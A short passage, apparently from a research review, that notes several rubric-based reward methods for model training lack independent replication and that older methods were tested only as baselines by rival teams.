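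These papers also don't include an independent replication of RubricArmor, Rubric Dropout, ProRubric or FORK. Rival teams have partly checked some older methods. OnlineRubrics beat the ordinary reward in Ryu and colleagues' experiments, and the *Chasing the Tail* method was the strongest existing approach that Yang and colleagues tried. But both teams used the older method as a baseline for a new one, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own proposal.
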